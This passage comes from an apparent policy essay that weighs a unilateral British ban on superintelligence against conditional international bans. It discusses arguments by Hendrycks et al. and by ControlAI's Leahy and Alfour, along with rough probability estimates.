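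There are reasons to expect the same with superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states put their own strength first because they cannot count on anyone else to protect them, and so try to preserve their power relative to rivals. If they are right, an American president would respond to what China was doing and give little weight to a British law. Two precedents are too few to estimate a probability from, but they make 5% seem generous for Britain acting alone. A chance of 1% would reduce the British total to 0.028, nearly all of it from DeepMind.

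Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state, so a country can have a selfish reason to want its rivals to stop. They expect governments to act on this by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A treaty could serve the same interest with less danger of war, but countries would sign it out of mutual fear, and seeing one country ban superintelligence first would add little to that motive.

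### ControlAI's case against banning data centres alone

Some of the strongest objections to acting alone come from ControlAI, the group behind the British bill. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour on the American debate over data centres, rejects both letting companies race ahead and a domestic ban on building data centres, like the moratorium Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March.

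Leahy and Alfour first argue that a moratorium on new data centres would not work, because companies would spend the money on better algorithms and run them on the chips they already had. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Training an equivalent now costs around $73. Some of that fall comes from better chips, which a moratorium would make harder to install, but researchers could still make progress without them.

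Companies could also build abroad, for instance in the United Arab Emirates. The Sanders bill would make this harder than a simple building ban would, because it would also stop exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Companies could still try to rent existing capacity overseas.

Their other argument is that a domestic ban amounts to "unilateral disarmament". Compute and current AI systems bring ASI closer, but they also help a country's army, scientists and businesses. If the United States gave up both on its own, it would have to hope that China did the same, and they see no reason why China would.

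Leahy and Alfour nevertheless think it is good for a country to ban ASI itself without waiting for others. The relocation argument seems to count against that too, since a company can move a superintelligence project just as it can move a building site. But they think nobody could control an ASI, so a country that bans it gives up nothing it could have used. Someone who thinks control is possible will also see an ASI ban as disarmament, and probably a more serious form of it.

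ControlAI's British draft does not follow this distinction closely, since it would restrict work on hacking skills in Britain whatever other countries did. By the essay's reasoning, that gives up something useful. ControlAI could answer that Britain has few frontier developers and less of a lead to lose, but a London security company would still be held back by the restriction while its American competitors were not.

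For precursors, Leahy and Alfour recommend international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Members would inspect one another, and countries that broke the rules would face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. They also say that states have a right to defend themselves against a country that pursues ASI. This would make an agreement harder to ignore, but governments might be reluctant to sign a text that could justify an attack on a data centre.

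A British ban that took effect only when the United States and China adopted the same rule would stop nothing in the meantime. If all three then stopped, with shares of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.1, enforcement of 0.8 and nine tenths of the work unable to relocate, the combined effect would be 0.68. To match the 0.046 effect of an unconditional British ban, the conditional law would have to raise the chance of all three stopping by about seven percentage points, which is a lot to expect of one Act of Parliament.

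However, a joint ban is worth more than its share suggests, because it leaves so few places where anyone could continue development. The conditional law would also cost much less, because it would restrict no company until the Americans accepted the same restriction. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks conclude. A conditional ban could be one of them.
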